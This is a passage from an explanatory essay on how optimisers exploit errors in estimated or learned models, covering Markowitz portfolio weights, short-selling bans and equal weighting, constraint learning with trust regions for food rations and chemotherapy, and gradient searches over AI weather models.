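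The standard method, mean-variance optimisation, dates from an article that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The levers are portfolio weights, the fractions of the investor's money in each asset. A weight is negative when the investor sells short, which means borrowing an asset and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. The forecast has two parts: a list μ of each asset's expected return above the safe interest rate, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each asset's return varies and how closely each pair moves together. The optimiser picks the weights w that maximise

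w′μ − (γ/2)·w′Σw

The first term is the portfolio's expected return. The second penalises its variance, and γ is larger for investors who dislike risk more. Without further constraints, the solution is w = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ. *DeePM* (2026), a paper on machine-learned portfolios, attributes the method's main difficulty to the inverse Σ⁻¹, which can turn small changes in the estimates into large changes in the weights.

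### Two nearly identical funds

Suppose two funds each truly return 8% a year above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.95. Neither is better, so the best mix is half and half. An analyst gets the risks exactly right but estimates the returns at 9% and 7%. The optimal weights are then in proportion to

9 − 0.95 × 7 = 2.35 and 7 − 0.95 × 9 = −1.55

The optimiser's portfolio weights, scaled to add up to 100%, are about 294% in the first fund and −194% in the second. If the analyst bans short selling, the optimiser puts everything in the first fund.

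| Portfolio | Predicted return | True return | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 8.0% | 8.0% | 19.7% |
| Unconstrained (294%, −194%) | 12.9% | 8.0% | 25.1% |
| No short selling (100%, 0%) | 9.0% | 8.0% | 20.0% |

The predicted gain of almost five points comes from model exploitation, and the investor takes on more risk to pursue it. The ban removes nearly all the damage, even though the resulting portfolio puts 100% in one asset and none in the other, which is far from an even split.

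Buying one fund and shorting the other is a bet on the difference between their returns. Most of their movements cancel, so the bet has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points a year. An estimated gain of 2 points looks high for so little risk, so the optimiser makes the bet very large. If the correlation were 0.5, the same estimates would give weights of 69% and 31%.

The size of such a bet is proportional to its estimated gain divided by its variance. With T years of data, the typical error in the estimated gain is the bet's standard deviation divided by √T. The resulting error in the bet's size is proportional to 1/(standard deviation × √T), so it is larger for less volatile bets. After ten years, the standard error of the difference between the two funds is 2 points, so a gap of at least 2 points would appear about a third of the time even if both funds had the same expected return. Reducing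 the standard error to half a point would take 160 years of data.

In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) called Markowitz's method error maximisation and made this his main criticism of it. He warned that unconstrained optimisation can do worse than giving every asset the same weight. *Grounding Investor Views* (2026) explains that the optimiser concentrates the portfolio in the assets whose returns the analyst has most overestimated. This is the optimiser's curse, and short selling makes it worse by letting the investor multiply the error.

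### A false constraint that lowers risk

Because expected returns are hard to estimate, some investors ignore them and choose the portfolio with the lowest variance. This amounts to assuming that all assets have the same expected return. Ignoring expected returns removes one source of error, but the minimum-variance portfolio still depends on estimated covariances and may contain large short positions.

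Suppose two shares have standard deviations of 20% and 30% and an estimated correlation of 0.9. In squared percentage points, their variances are 400 and 900 and their covariance is 540. The second share tends to move in the same direction as the first but by more, so shorting some of it cancels part of the first share's risk. The minimum-variance weights are 164% and −64%.

Such short positions are not always mistakes. Green and Hollifield argued in 1992 that if one dominant factor, such as the whole market, drives most returns, the truly best portfolio contains extreme negative weights. By that argument, a ban on short selling should raise risk. Jagannathan and Ma explained in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (2003) why such a ban often lowered risk in practice.

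They proved that a minimum-variance portfolio with a ban on short selling is the same as one without the ban, computed from an altered covariance matrix. If Sᵢⱼ is the estimated covariance of shares i and j, the altered value is

S̃ᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − λᵢ − λⱼ

Here λᵢ is zero for every share in the constrained portfolio. For a share that the ban keeps out, λᵢ is the amount by which its covariance with the portfolio exceeds the portfolio's own variance. In the example, the constrained portfolio holds only the first share, so λ for the second is 540 − 400 = 140. This adjustment lowers the covariance from 540 to 400 and the second share's variance by twice 140, from 900 to 620. With these figures and no ban, an optimiser still puts everything in the first share. Imposing the ban is therefore equivalent to lowering the estimated correlation from 0.90 to 0.80 and the second share's standard deviation from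 30% to 25%.

Whether that helps depends on the true correlation. The next table keeps the estimate at 0.9 and varies the truth.

| True correlation | Truly best weight in second share | Standard deviation without ban | Standard deviation with ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −4% | 23.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.8 | −24% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.9 | −64% | 17.6% | 20.0% |

The best portfolio shorts the second share in all three cases, so a ban on short selling always rules it out. The ban still lowers risk in the first two cases, because errors in the estimate would otherwise lead the optimiser to short far too much. In the third case the estimate is right, and the ban adds 2.4 points of risk.

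With hundreds of shares, the first two cases become more likely. The optimiser shorts the shares with the highest estimated covariances, and the highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high, so the ban mostly reduces figures that needed reducing. In Jagannathan and Ma's tests, once the ban was in place, the plain sample covariance matrix did almost as well as more elaborate estimates, such as those from factor models, from daily instead of monthly returns, and from shrinkage, which pulls each figure towards a common value. This may be because the ban had already made most of the correction that a better estimator would make.

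*A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, later corrected an error in the original proofs, which had left out a term that matters when the investor also caps each weight. The formula for the ban on short positions alone still holds. The note also shows that, for normally distributed returns, the altered covariance matrix is the best-fitting one whose minimum-variance portfolio contains no short positions. Here, constraining the decision is the same as constraining the model, whereas these were separate choices in the earlier cases.

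### Equal weights

An investor with N assets can avoid estimation by putting 1/N of the money in each. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with fourteen optimising models on seven data sets. They found that none was consistently better on trading volume, risk-adjusted return or the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation.

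In their 2006 draft, *1/N*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal estimated returns and covariances each month from the previous 120 months, computed the weights and recorded the next month's return. The table compares the results with those of weights chosen in hindsight from the whole record. All figures are monthly Sharpe ratios.

| Assets | Optimised in hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
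|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indices | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value, plus four factors | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The middle column shows mean-variance optimisation without constraints. In a data set of US industries, its weights ranged from −3,797,409% to +969,094%. These weights are absurd partly because they were rescaled to total 100%. When the planned purchases and short sales nearly cancel, scaling their small net total up to 100% inflates every position.

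A ban on short selling helped but was not enough by itself. DeMiguel and colleagues show that in mean-variance optimisation the ban is equivalent to raising the estimated returns of the assets it excludes. In the two-fund example, it has the same effect as raising the second fund's estimate from 7% to 8.55%. The mean-variance portfolio with the ban still had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six data sets for which the draft gives results. The minimum-variance portfolio with the ban had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six, but chance could explain most of these differences.

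They also calculated how much data an optimiser needs. Let S be the best attainable Sharpe ratio, E the Sharpe ratio of equal weights and M the number of months of data. If the covariances are known and only the returns need estimating, optimisation wins on average when

S² − E² > N/M

The left side is the gain from perfect optimisation, and the right side is the loss from estimating N expected returns. With S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, the values used for the American stock market, the gain is 0.0081. The optimiser therefore needs about 3,100 months of data for 25 assets, or more than 250 years, and more than 6,000 months for 50 assets. With 25 assets and the usual 120 months, the loss is 0.208, about 26 times the gain. Errors in the covariances add comparatively little to the loss.

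These figures depend heavily on the assumption that equal weights achieve 80% of the best possible ratio. With S = 0.40 and E = 0.20, values close to those for the S&P sectors, 25 assets need only a little over 200 months of data.

DeMiguel and colleagues tested the ban on short selling in simulated markets, where they could generate as much data as they liked. The ban improved the mean-variance portfolio when there were few months of data and made it worse when there were many. With enough data, the bias the ban introduces hurts performance more than the estimation error it prevents would.

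### Why equal weights do so well

Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, supply a theory for these results. When the number of assets is a sizeable fraction η of the number of months, the plain optimiser achieves only a fraction of the best Sharpe ratio S, approximately

√[(1 − η)/(1 + η/S²)]

The fraction is 27% for 25 assets, 120 months and a best annual ratio of 0.5, which is roughly that of the American market. Adding months does not help if the number of assets grows proportionally.

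Equal weights are close to optimal if a single factor drives all returns and each asset's remaining risk is independent enough to average out. In Yuan and Zhou's simulations of such a market, where the best possible annual Sharpe ratio was 0.5, equal weights reached 0.475 with 25 assets and 0.497 with 100. Equal weighting therefore relies on an assumption about the market's structure, even though it uses no data.

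Yuan and Zhou doubt that the assumption holds exactly for the S&P 500. They sorted its shares into 100 portfolios by company size and found that weights chosen in hindsight over 778 months had an annual ratio of 1.63, compared with about 0.55 for equal weights. Most of that gap is probably noise. If returns were normal and the best true ratio were 0.55, weights chosen in hindsight would have a ratio of about 1.45 with that many portfolios and months. The evidence against the assumption is stronger with ten portfolios, where the hindsight ratio was 0.97 and noise would explain a ratio of only about 0.68.

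### In defence of optimisation

Mark Kritzman argued in 2006 that error maximisation was hype. One of his two examples used share indices of eight countries with almost identical estimated returns. When assets are close substitutes, the weights may swing widely, but swapping one asset for another barely changes the portfolio. This holds in the two-fund example as long as short selling is banned, because putting everything in one fund is only slightly riskier than splitting the money equally. It no longer holds once the optimiser can borrow and sell one fund to buy more of the other. Michaud, who runs a firm with a competing method, replied that Kritzman's optimised portfolios did worse on average than equal weights even in his own examples.

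*In Defense of Optimization*, a 2010 article, blamed the forecasts. An average of a few recent years estimates future returns poorly, and some of the values it produces are ones no experienced investor would accept. The trade magazine Benefits Canada made the same case to pension managers, objecting that equal weighting leaves out essential investment knowledge. DeMiguel and colleagues found that using all past data instead of the latest 120 months improved results only slightly, so longer records alone are a weak remedy. Replacing the averages with plausible assumptions is a stronger remedy, and it is itself a structural constraint.

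*Grounding Investor Views* builds on the Black-Litterman model, which starts from the expected returns that would make the market's existing portfolio optimal. The model then adjusts those returns according to the investor's views and how confident the investor is in each. If the market held the two funds equally, the model would start from 8% for both.

The weights depend heavily on how far the estimated returns are pulled towards a common value. Halving the gap between the two funds' estimates, to 8.5% and 7.5%, still gives weights of 172% and −72%. Reducing it by nine tenths gives 74% and 26%, with a standard deviation of 19.8%. In DeMiguel and colleagues' tests, a standard shrinkage method moved the estimated returns between 31% and 66% of the way to a common value, which may be why it did little better than plain optimisation.

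Lassance, Vanderveken and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, limit the number of assets before optimising. They assume that every pair of assets has the same correlation when calculating the best number, but not when setting the weights. At typical correlations between shares, the best number is slightly less than half the number of months of data, so an investor with 120 months should use slightly fewer than 60 assets. They tested this on seven data sets of about 100 assets each, with ten simple ways of choosing which assets to keep. The smaller portfolios significantly outperformed portfolios of all the assets in almost 90% of the combinations they tried.

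Some of the ten selection rules also beat equal weights consistently after trading costs. This improves on the 2009 results, but an investor would have had to choose one of those rules beforehand.

### Machine-learned forecasts

Yuan and Zhou found that adding machine-learned portfolios to equal weights improved performance substantially, provided those portfolios were profitable, but warned that the profits may not last. Malamud, Jensen and colleagues (*Machine learning and the implementable efficient frontier*, 2026) found that return forecasts that ignore trading costs rely too much on short-lived signals. Following those signals requires so much trading that returns after costs are poor. The paper's method includes trading costs in the optimisation and earns more after costs at each level of risk. These costs penalise changes to the portfolio, as Sims's work on monetary policy penalises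 changes to the policy instrument, but here the penalty is money the investor pays.

*Zero Variance Portfolio* (2026) cites evidence that models with very many parameters can predict returns better than simplified ones, even when the larger models fit past returns exactly. One such method is ridgeless regression, which selects the smallest coefficients that fit past returns exactly. This shrinks its estimates even though nobody has imposed a limit on them.

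Other systems skip the separate forecast and train a neural network to choose the weights directly. *DeePM* reports that this has outperformed the two-step method, but objects that such networks must learn every economic relationship from scratch. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025) keeps more structure. Its network cleans up the covariance matrix used to compute a minimum-variance portfolio, and the correlations it produces must be symmetric and mutually consistent. Unlike a ban on short selling, these requirements match properties that the true correlations of any set of assets have, so imposing them cannot introduce bias.

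*MemTrial* (2026) applies an older safeguard to a language model that manages a portfolio and learns from its past decisions. The system pulls the portfolio weights the model chooses towards a conservative reference portfolio. It relies on memories of past decisions only if they pass a statistical test of whether such memories have helped to predict results on new data.

Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from tests on historical data. The survey *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) describes AlphaPortfolio, a reinforcement-learning system with large reported risk-adjusted returns on data it was not trained on. The survey cautions that such results depend on the choice of assets, trading intervals and assumed costs, and on whether the researchers account for the other designs they tried. Because anyone can look up what a portfolio would have earned, a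 researcher can compare a thousand designs on past returns, and the optimiser's curse then applies to the best of them.

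## Food baskets and drug regimens: keeping the solution inside the data

An aid agency has to predict how much people would have liked a food basket it never delivered, and a hospital has to predict how its patients would have fared on other drugs. Neither can look up these outcomes the way an investor can look up past returns.

In constraint learning, an analyst fits a model to past decisions and their outcomes, then uses it as the objective or a constraint in a larger optimisation problem, alongside constraints known in advance, such as a budget. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) developed a general version of the method in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* and applied it to food aid and chemotherapy. They point out that an error in a learned objective leads to a worse choice than necessary, whereas an error in a learned constraint can lead to an unacceptable one,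 such as a food basket that nobody will eat.

### Cheap food that people will eat

The first problem was to plan daily rations in Syria for the World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency. The optimiser chose the amounts of 25 foods and their delivery routes to minimise total cost. Each ration had to meet nutritional requirements and have a palatability score of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 (inedible) to 1.

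An earlier version of the plan kept food palatable with rules agreed with nutrition experts, such as 200 to 600 grams of cereals and grains a day. Maragno and colleagues replaced these rules with a learned model. They had no survey of local tastes, so they simulated 121,589 baskets and scored them with a formula that favours the middle of each expert range. They then optimised the basket under 100 sets of costs and calculated each chosen basket's true score with the formula. The table shows mean squared errors in the predicted score.

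| Model | Validation baskets | Chosen baskets, no trust region | Chosen baskets, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

For the boosted trees, the typical error (the square root of these figures) was about 0.08 on validation baskets and 0.50 on the baskets the search chose. An error of 0.50 is as large as the difference between an acceptable basket and an inedible one. The trust region reduced the error on chosen baskets to 0.13.

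The trust region was the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. With two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point x lies in the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the recorded points x₁ to x_N, so the optimiser must find weights λ that satisfy

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N

λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N = 1, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

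These constraints are linear, so standard software can handle them without computing the hull's faces, but they add one variable for every data point. With boosted trees, the average solving time rose from half a second to a minute.

The food problem was a favourable test for a convex hull. The palatability formula measures distance from one ideal mix of food groups, so a blend of two acceptable baskets is always acceptable. Because the formula comes from the experts' ranges, the test shows that a model can relearn those rules and stay accurate during a search, but it provides no evidence about what people in Syria like to eat.

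### A hull with an empty middle

Suppose a hospital has given a drug in four ways. Every 10 mg of the total dose raises the share of patients with severe side effects by one percentage point, but the analyst doesn't know this.

| Dose per treatment | Treatments per cycle | Severe side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 2 | 20% |
| 80 mg | 2 | 16% |
| 20 mg | 10 | 20% |
| 20 mg | 8 | 16% |

The analyst fits a straight-line model and finds that

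rate = 0.2 × dose + 2 × treatments − 4

matches all four rows exactly. Separate limits on the two inputs would permit 100 mg ten times, which is five times the largest total dose on record. The model predicts side effects in 36% of patients, but the true figure is 100%. The hull excludes this regimen, because no weighted average of the four rows has both inputs at their maximum.

However, 60 mg given six times is the average of the first and third rows, so it lies in the hull. The model predicts a rate of 20%, but the total dose is 360 mg and the true rate is 36%. The hospital has only given large doses rarely or small doses often, and the hull includes the empty region between the two.

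### Chemotherapy regimens

Maragno and colleagues' second problem was to design drug regimens for advanced stomach cancer, using records from 1979 to 2012 of 495 clinical trial arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment). The optimiser chose up to three of 28 drugs and their doses to maximise predicted survival, with limits on predicted side effects. The models were trained on 320 arms up to 2008, and the optimiser then proposed regimens for the patient groups in 96 later arms.

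Three numbers describe each drug in a regimen: whether the regimen includes it (1 or 0), its average daily dose and its highest single dose. A weighted average of ones and zeros can equal 1 only if every regimen with positive weight has a 1, and can equal 0 only if every such regimen has a 0. The regimens being averaged must therefore all contain the same drugs. The search could adjust the doses in a combination from an earlier trial, but it could not propose a new combination.

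| | Regimen actually given | Limits on each side effect | Limit on the overall rate only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 10.9 months | 12.1 months | 12.5 months |
| Groups within the overall limit | 85% | 94% | 91% |
| Groups within the blood toxicity limit | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| Groups within the infection limit | 88% | 89% | 80% |

When the search limited only the overall rate of side effects, it gained about 0.4 months of predicted survival but chose regimens that exceeded the blood toxicity and infection limits more often than the original treatments did. Adding a limit for each side effect fixed this.

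No patient received the proposed regimens. Every figure in the table is the average prediction of several models fitted to all the trials, including those used to train the optimiser's models. The two sets of models may therefore share errors, a weakness that Bastani and colleagues found in many published gains. The optimiser's models were also weak. On later trials they explained 45% of the variation in survival, but only 8% to 20% of the variation in each measure of side effects. A trust region keeps the search near the data but can't make a poor model accurate there. Maragno and colleagues also assume no confounding, and a hull would not correct any that exists.

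### Leaving out the empty regions

One remedy is to sort the data into clusters and require the solution to lie in the hull of a single cluster. In the hospital example, this permits 80 to 100 mg twice, or 20 mg eight to ten times, and excludes 60 mg six times. In the food problem, Maragno and colleagues found that using 50 clusters raised the average cost by less than 0.25%. It also cut computing time by 89%, because the computer could search the clusters in parallel.

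Shi and colleagues proposed using an isolation forest, a standard tool for detecting outliers. Each tree splits the data at random values of randomly chosen inputs. An unusual point tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a point in a crowd. The constraint rejects any solution that a tree isolates within a set number of splits, five or six in their tests. Because the trees divide the space into boxes, the permitted region can have gaps.

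Other methods limit the solution's distance from the data or subtract a penalty that grows with that distance. Schweidtmann and colleagues note that when new experiments are possible, the same measure can instead be used to encourage exploration away from the data. A related approach, common in materials design, trains the model itself to give low predictions far from the data.

The choice of distance matters. Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a point lies from the average of the data, allowing for correlations. In the hospital example, the average is 55 mg given 5.5 times, which is in the middle of the gap, so the Mahalanobis distance is smallest where there are no data. The distance to the nearest recorded regimen would be large there.

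Shi and colleagues compared these methods on seven mathematical functions with known minimums. They ran 210 searches per method, using ten data sets for each function and three kinds of model. An unrestricted search fell short of the true optimum, and the first column below shows how much of that shortfall each method removed on average.

| Trust region | Shortfall removed | Reduction in prediction error |
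|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73% | 82% |
| Outlier classifier (one-class support vector machine) | 62% | 75% |
| Distance to the nearest recorded point | 58% | 63% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46% | 52% |
| Convex hull | 44% | 50% |
| Distance to a plane through the data | 21% | 23% |

The last method probably does badly because a point can lie exactly on the plane and still be far from all the data.

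A trust region can greatly improve on an unrestricted search and still give a poor result. On one function with a minimum of 0, searches over a neural network found points with an average true value of 9,026 without a trust region, 1,015 with the hull and 107 with the isolation forest. The best-looking point already in the data averaged 110. On another function, the best-looking point averaged 63, and no search over the neural network did better with any trust region. An analyst should therefore compare a proposed solution with repeating the best past decision.

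The tests also favour regions that stay close to the middle of the data, because Shi and colleagues centred the data on the true optimum. When they repeated the experiment without the points around the optimum, the isolation forest still gave the best solution in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model, although the remaining data surrounded the optimum.

### Adding the outcome to the hull

An ordinary convex hull constrains only the inputs. In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer (2025) also constrain the outcomes, requiring the solution and its predicted outcome together to be a weighted average of past decisions and their recorded outcomes.

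They illustrate this by minimising the function (x − 1.75)², recorded at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The true minimum is at 1.75, one of the recorded points. A straight line fitted to the four points is roughly 0.5x − 0.41. Within the ordinary hull, from 1 to 3, the line is lowest at x = 1, where the predicted value is 0.09 but the recorded value is 0.56. The extended hull excludes the pair (1, 0.09) and moves the solution to about 1.37, where the prediction is 0.28 and the true value is 0.14.

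The extended hull would not have helped the hospital, because it contains a regimen of 60 mg six times with a 20% rate of side effects. That point is exactly the average of two recorded rows, including their outcomes.

Zhu and Burer also tested the method on a company that sets prices for two competing products to maximise revenue, while keeping total demand within what it can supply. They fitted a quadratic model of demand to 1,000 random pairs of prices and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. The table gives median errors as multiples of the error when each price is limited separately.

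| Trust region | Predicted demand | Demand above the supply limit | Estimate of the best revenue | Distance from the best prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Convex hull | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Isolation forest | 0.67 | 0.66 | 3.81 | 4.97 |
| Extended hull | 0.16 | 0.11 | 10.81 | 16.92 |
| Extended hull, slightly widened | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

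The extended hull made the demand forecast much more accurate at the chosen prices, but those prices were 17 times further from the best ones. One of the best prices is at the top of the permitted range, where the data end. The extended hull is probably thin there, so even a small prediction error forces the search back towards the middle.

Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how much breaking a constraint costs. Zhu and Burer think it is, because a plan that breaks a constraint can't be truly optimal. But a company that runs slightly short of stock may lose less money than one whose prices are far from the best, and the ratios alone aren't enough to tell how much either error would cost.

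### The price of staying close

Any trust region limits how much a search can gain. If the outcome is linear in the inputs and there are no other constraints, one of the recorded decisions is always a best point in the convex hull, so the search can't improve on the records. The search can do better only if the response is curved or if there are constraints that the past decisions did not face.

Zhu and Burer's study of avocado prices shows how much predicted profit can depend on the choice of trust region. Its boosted-tree demand model used sales from eight US regions between 2015 and 2022. Without a trust region, the search set the price at the maximum of $2.00 in seven of the eight regions and predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million. The prediction fell to $39.5 million with separate price limits, $38.0 million with the hull, $34.4 million with the isolation forest and $32.5 million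 with the extended hull. Nobody charged these prices, so the $13 million difference could be model exploitation, real profit forgone or a mixture of the two.

Maragno and colleagues recovered some of the gain by letting the solution lie up to a distance ε outside the hull. In a simplified food problem, costs fell as ε grew, and true palatability stayed close to the required 0.5 until ε reached about 0.25, so the model was still reliable a short way beyond its data. They also cite evidence that when there are very many inputs, almost every new case falls outside the hull of the old ones, yet models often predict such cases well. In such problems, a strict hull may exclude most of the good decisions.

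The right amount of loosening varies by problem. In one of Zhu and Burer's tests, with five inputs and a learned constraint, a 5% widening of the extended hull cut the error in the estimated optimum by more than half and caused no violations at the median. A 10% widening cut the remaining error by more than half, but brought back about a quarter of the violation seen with separate limits. In the two-product pricing test, even the smaller widening removed all the protection. Zhu and Burer could see these effects because they knew the true functions, and they say they have no firm guidelines for choosing a region in practice.

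### Moving the region through the data

The methods so far fit one model to all the data and search it once. In *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) alternate between fitting and searching. Their method starts at a point within the data, fits a simple model to the nearest records, and searches inside the hull of those records. It then repeats the process with the records nearest to the solution. The search region moves, but the method collects no new data, so it can't check a prediction by trying the decision.

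They tested it on a problem with a curved constraint, 100 noisy data points and a true optimum of 0. A single polynomial fitted to all the data gave a solution with a value of −11,614, which violated the constraint enormously. The paper mentions no trust region for that search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of refitting. The dynamic method took 30 steps, and 16 of its solutions came from local models that passed an accuracy test. Six of those 16 satisfied the true constraint, and the best had a value of 0.05. An analyst who didn't know the true constraint could not have identified those six.

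In a version of the food problem with 5,000 baskets, local decision trees, which used 600 to 1,200 baskets at each step, led to almost exactly the same basket as a neural network fitted to all the data. This agreement suggests that nutrition and cost determined the basket and that the palatability limit had little effect. The solutions reached the lowest cost at the second step, moved away from it and returned at the tenth. Öztekin and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule rarely took effect.

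For concrete, the aim was to find the cheapest mixture with a predicted strength of at least 45 megapascals. The dynamic method found one costing 48.8 within eight seconds, while a search over a large random forest took 138 seconds and found one costing 52.9. Nobody made and tested either mixture, and picking the cheapest of many solutions from different models risks the optimiser's curse.

### When nothing in the region qualifies

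A trust region may contain no point that satisfies a learned constraint. If the hospital wants a side-effect rate of at most 15%, no regimen in the hull qualifies, because the lowest predicted rate there is 16%.

The analyst can relax the limit, widen the region or accept a penalised violation. Öztekin and colleagues keep the solution inside the region but let it break the learned constraint, subject to a penalty. In the example, this would return a regimen with a predicted rate of 16%. It might be 80 mg twice, where the prediction is right, or 50 mg five times, where the true rate is 25%. Widening the region slightly would admit 75 mg twice, with a predicted and true rate of 15%. Widening is the better remedy here, though the hospital could not know that from its records.

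Maragno and colleagues left patient groups out of their results when the method found no feasible regimen for them, so the average gains do not cover those patients. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 85 groups, which implies that about 11 of the 96 had no feasible regimen. They suggest that doctors could help judge whether a looser limit or a wider region would be appropriate in such cases.

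### What a shape constraint adds

Using a trust region means assuming only that the model is reliable near its data. Price limits in working retail and airline systems reflect the same caution. A shape constraint instead relies on knowledge that holds beyond the data. Iyer's pricing rules, for example, applied to discounts that no shop had tried.

Suppose the hospital's doctors know that side effects depend only on the total dose. The analyst can then replace the two inputs with their product. This rules out 60 mg six times, which is inside the hull but totals 360 mg, far above anything in the records. It also permits 40 mg five times, because its total of 200 mg is similar to totals in the records, even though the regimen is outside the hull.

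If the doctors are wrong, and a large single dose is dangerous in itself, the same rule would treat 200 mg at once as no riskier than 20 mg given ten times. The hull would have excluded that single dose, because the hospital has never given more than 100 mg at a time. An analyst can use both constraints together, but that would also exclude the safe regimen of 40 mg five times.

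## Weather models searched for a better or more extreme forecast

A search over a weather model can adjust more than ten million numbers, whereas the search for a cheap food basket chose the amounts of only 25 foods. The numbers describe the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure of the whole atmosphere when the forecast starts. A convex hull of recorded states would be of little use with so many inputs, so researchers have had to limit these searches in other ways.

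Researchers search over the starting state of the atmosphere for two reasons, even though they can't control it. Some take weather that has already happened and look for the starting state that would have produced the most accurate forecast. Others look for a starting state, close to a real one, that leads to a worse heatwave or storm than anyone has recorded. If either search exploits the model's errors, it produces a false belief about the weather, which may mislead forecasters or people who plan flood defences.

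### How the search works

AI weather models learn from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. The usual one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast by another six hours, so 40 steps give ten days.

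These models are differentiable, which means that software can work backwards through all 40 steps and calculate how a small change in each starting value would alter the forecast. The list of these effects is called the gradient. If x is the starting state, L the error of the forecast and η a small step size, each round of the search replaces x with

x − η·∂L/∂x

and runs the forecast again. Meteorologists have long done similar calculations with physics-based models, but they had to write separate code for the derivatives, and each round was slow. With an AI model, hundreds of rounds are practical.

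A model can forecast well and still have a poor gradient, much as the machine-learning models of shipping barely responded to speed. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) raises the possibility that one family of climate models has this problem.

Gradients also become less reliable as the forecast gets longer, because weather is chaotic. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) measured this for inputs that people could actually control, the strengths of a climate intervention in five bands. It calculated the gradient from twelve different weather states. With 14-day simulations, a single gradient typically pointed 9° away from the average of the twelve, which makes each step about 1% less effective than it could be. With 28-day simulations, the angle was 41° and each step was 24% less effective.

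### Starting states fitted in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, fitted GraphCast's starting state for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. They began each search with the ERA5 state, compared the forecast with ERA5 over the next two weeks, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference. They fitted the first two days before gradually extending the period, because a long forecast is hard to fit all at once.

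The mean squared error on day ten fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% on every date. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim fitted 32 days instead of 14, and these forecasts kept some skill until day 33. Meteorologists usually put the limit for a single forecast at about two weeks.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the search used the weather that followed. The search may have corrected mistakes in ERA5's starting states, which would mean that large-scale weather is predictable much further ahead than meteorologists thought. Or it may have picked inaccurate starting states whose errors cancel GraphCast's own.

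A small example shows how errors in the starting data and errors in the model can mix. Suppose a disturbance in the atmosphere has a true strength of 10 and doubles to 20 over four days. The archive wrongly records its starting strength as 8. Model A multiplies the starting strength by 1.6 and model B by 1.8, so both make disturbances grow too slowly.

| Starting strength | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast |
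|---|---|---|
| 8 (archive) | 12.8 | 14.4 |
| 10 (truth) | 16.0 | 18.0 |
| 12.5 (fitted to model A) | 20.0 | 22.5 |

A search over model A finds a starting value of 12.5, which gives a perfect forecast of 20. This start is 4.5 higher than the archived value, but only 2 of that increase corrects the archive's error. The other 2.5 compensates for model A's slow growth, so the fitted start is further from the truth than the archived value was. Improving a forecast by cancelling the model's error is called model exploitation, and it also affects agents trained inside learned simulators.

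Starting model B from 12.5 reveals part of the problem, because its miss shrinks by only 55%, from 5.6 to 2.5, whereas model A's disappears. But model B still improves even though the new start is worse than the old one, so an improvement in a second model is weaker evidence of a better starting state than it seems.

### The test with a second model

Vonich and Hakim ran this test by giving GraphCast's fitted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. On average, Pangu-Weather's error fell most on day four, by 21%, and some of its forecasts got worse. GraphCast's error fell by 62% on day four, a fairer comparison than the 86% on day ten. These figures are for squared errors, so the typical error on day four fell by roughly 38% in GraphCast and 11% in Pangu-Weather.

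The result overturned an earlier one from 2024, when Vonich and Hakim fitted a starting state for a single event, the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Both models' ten-day forecasts improved by similar amounts, and the researchers took this as a sign that GraphCast's own errors played little part.

The gap between 62% and 21% suggests that much of GraphCast's gain came from cancelling its own errors, but it doesn't measure how much. Pangu-Weather's own errors may hide the benefit of a better starting state. Pangu-Weather also accepts only one of the two starting states that the search adjusted, and it has no inputs for vertical wind or rainfall. Its grid is finer, so Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate the fitted states, which adds some error.

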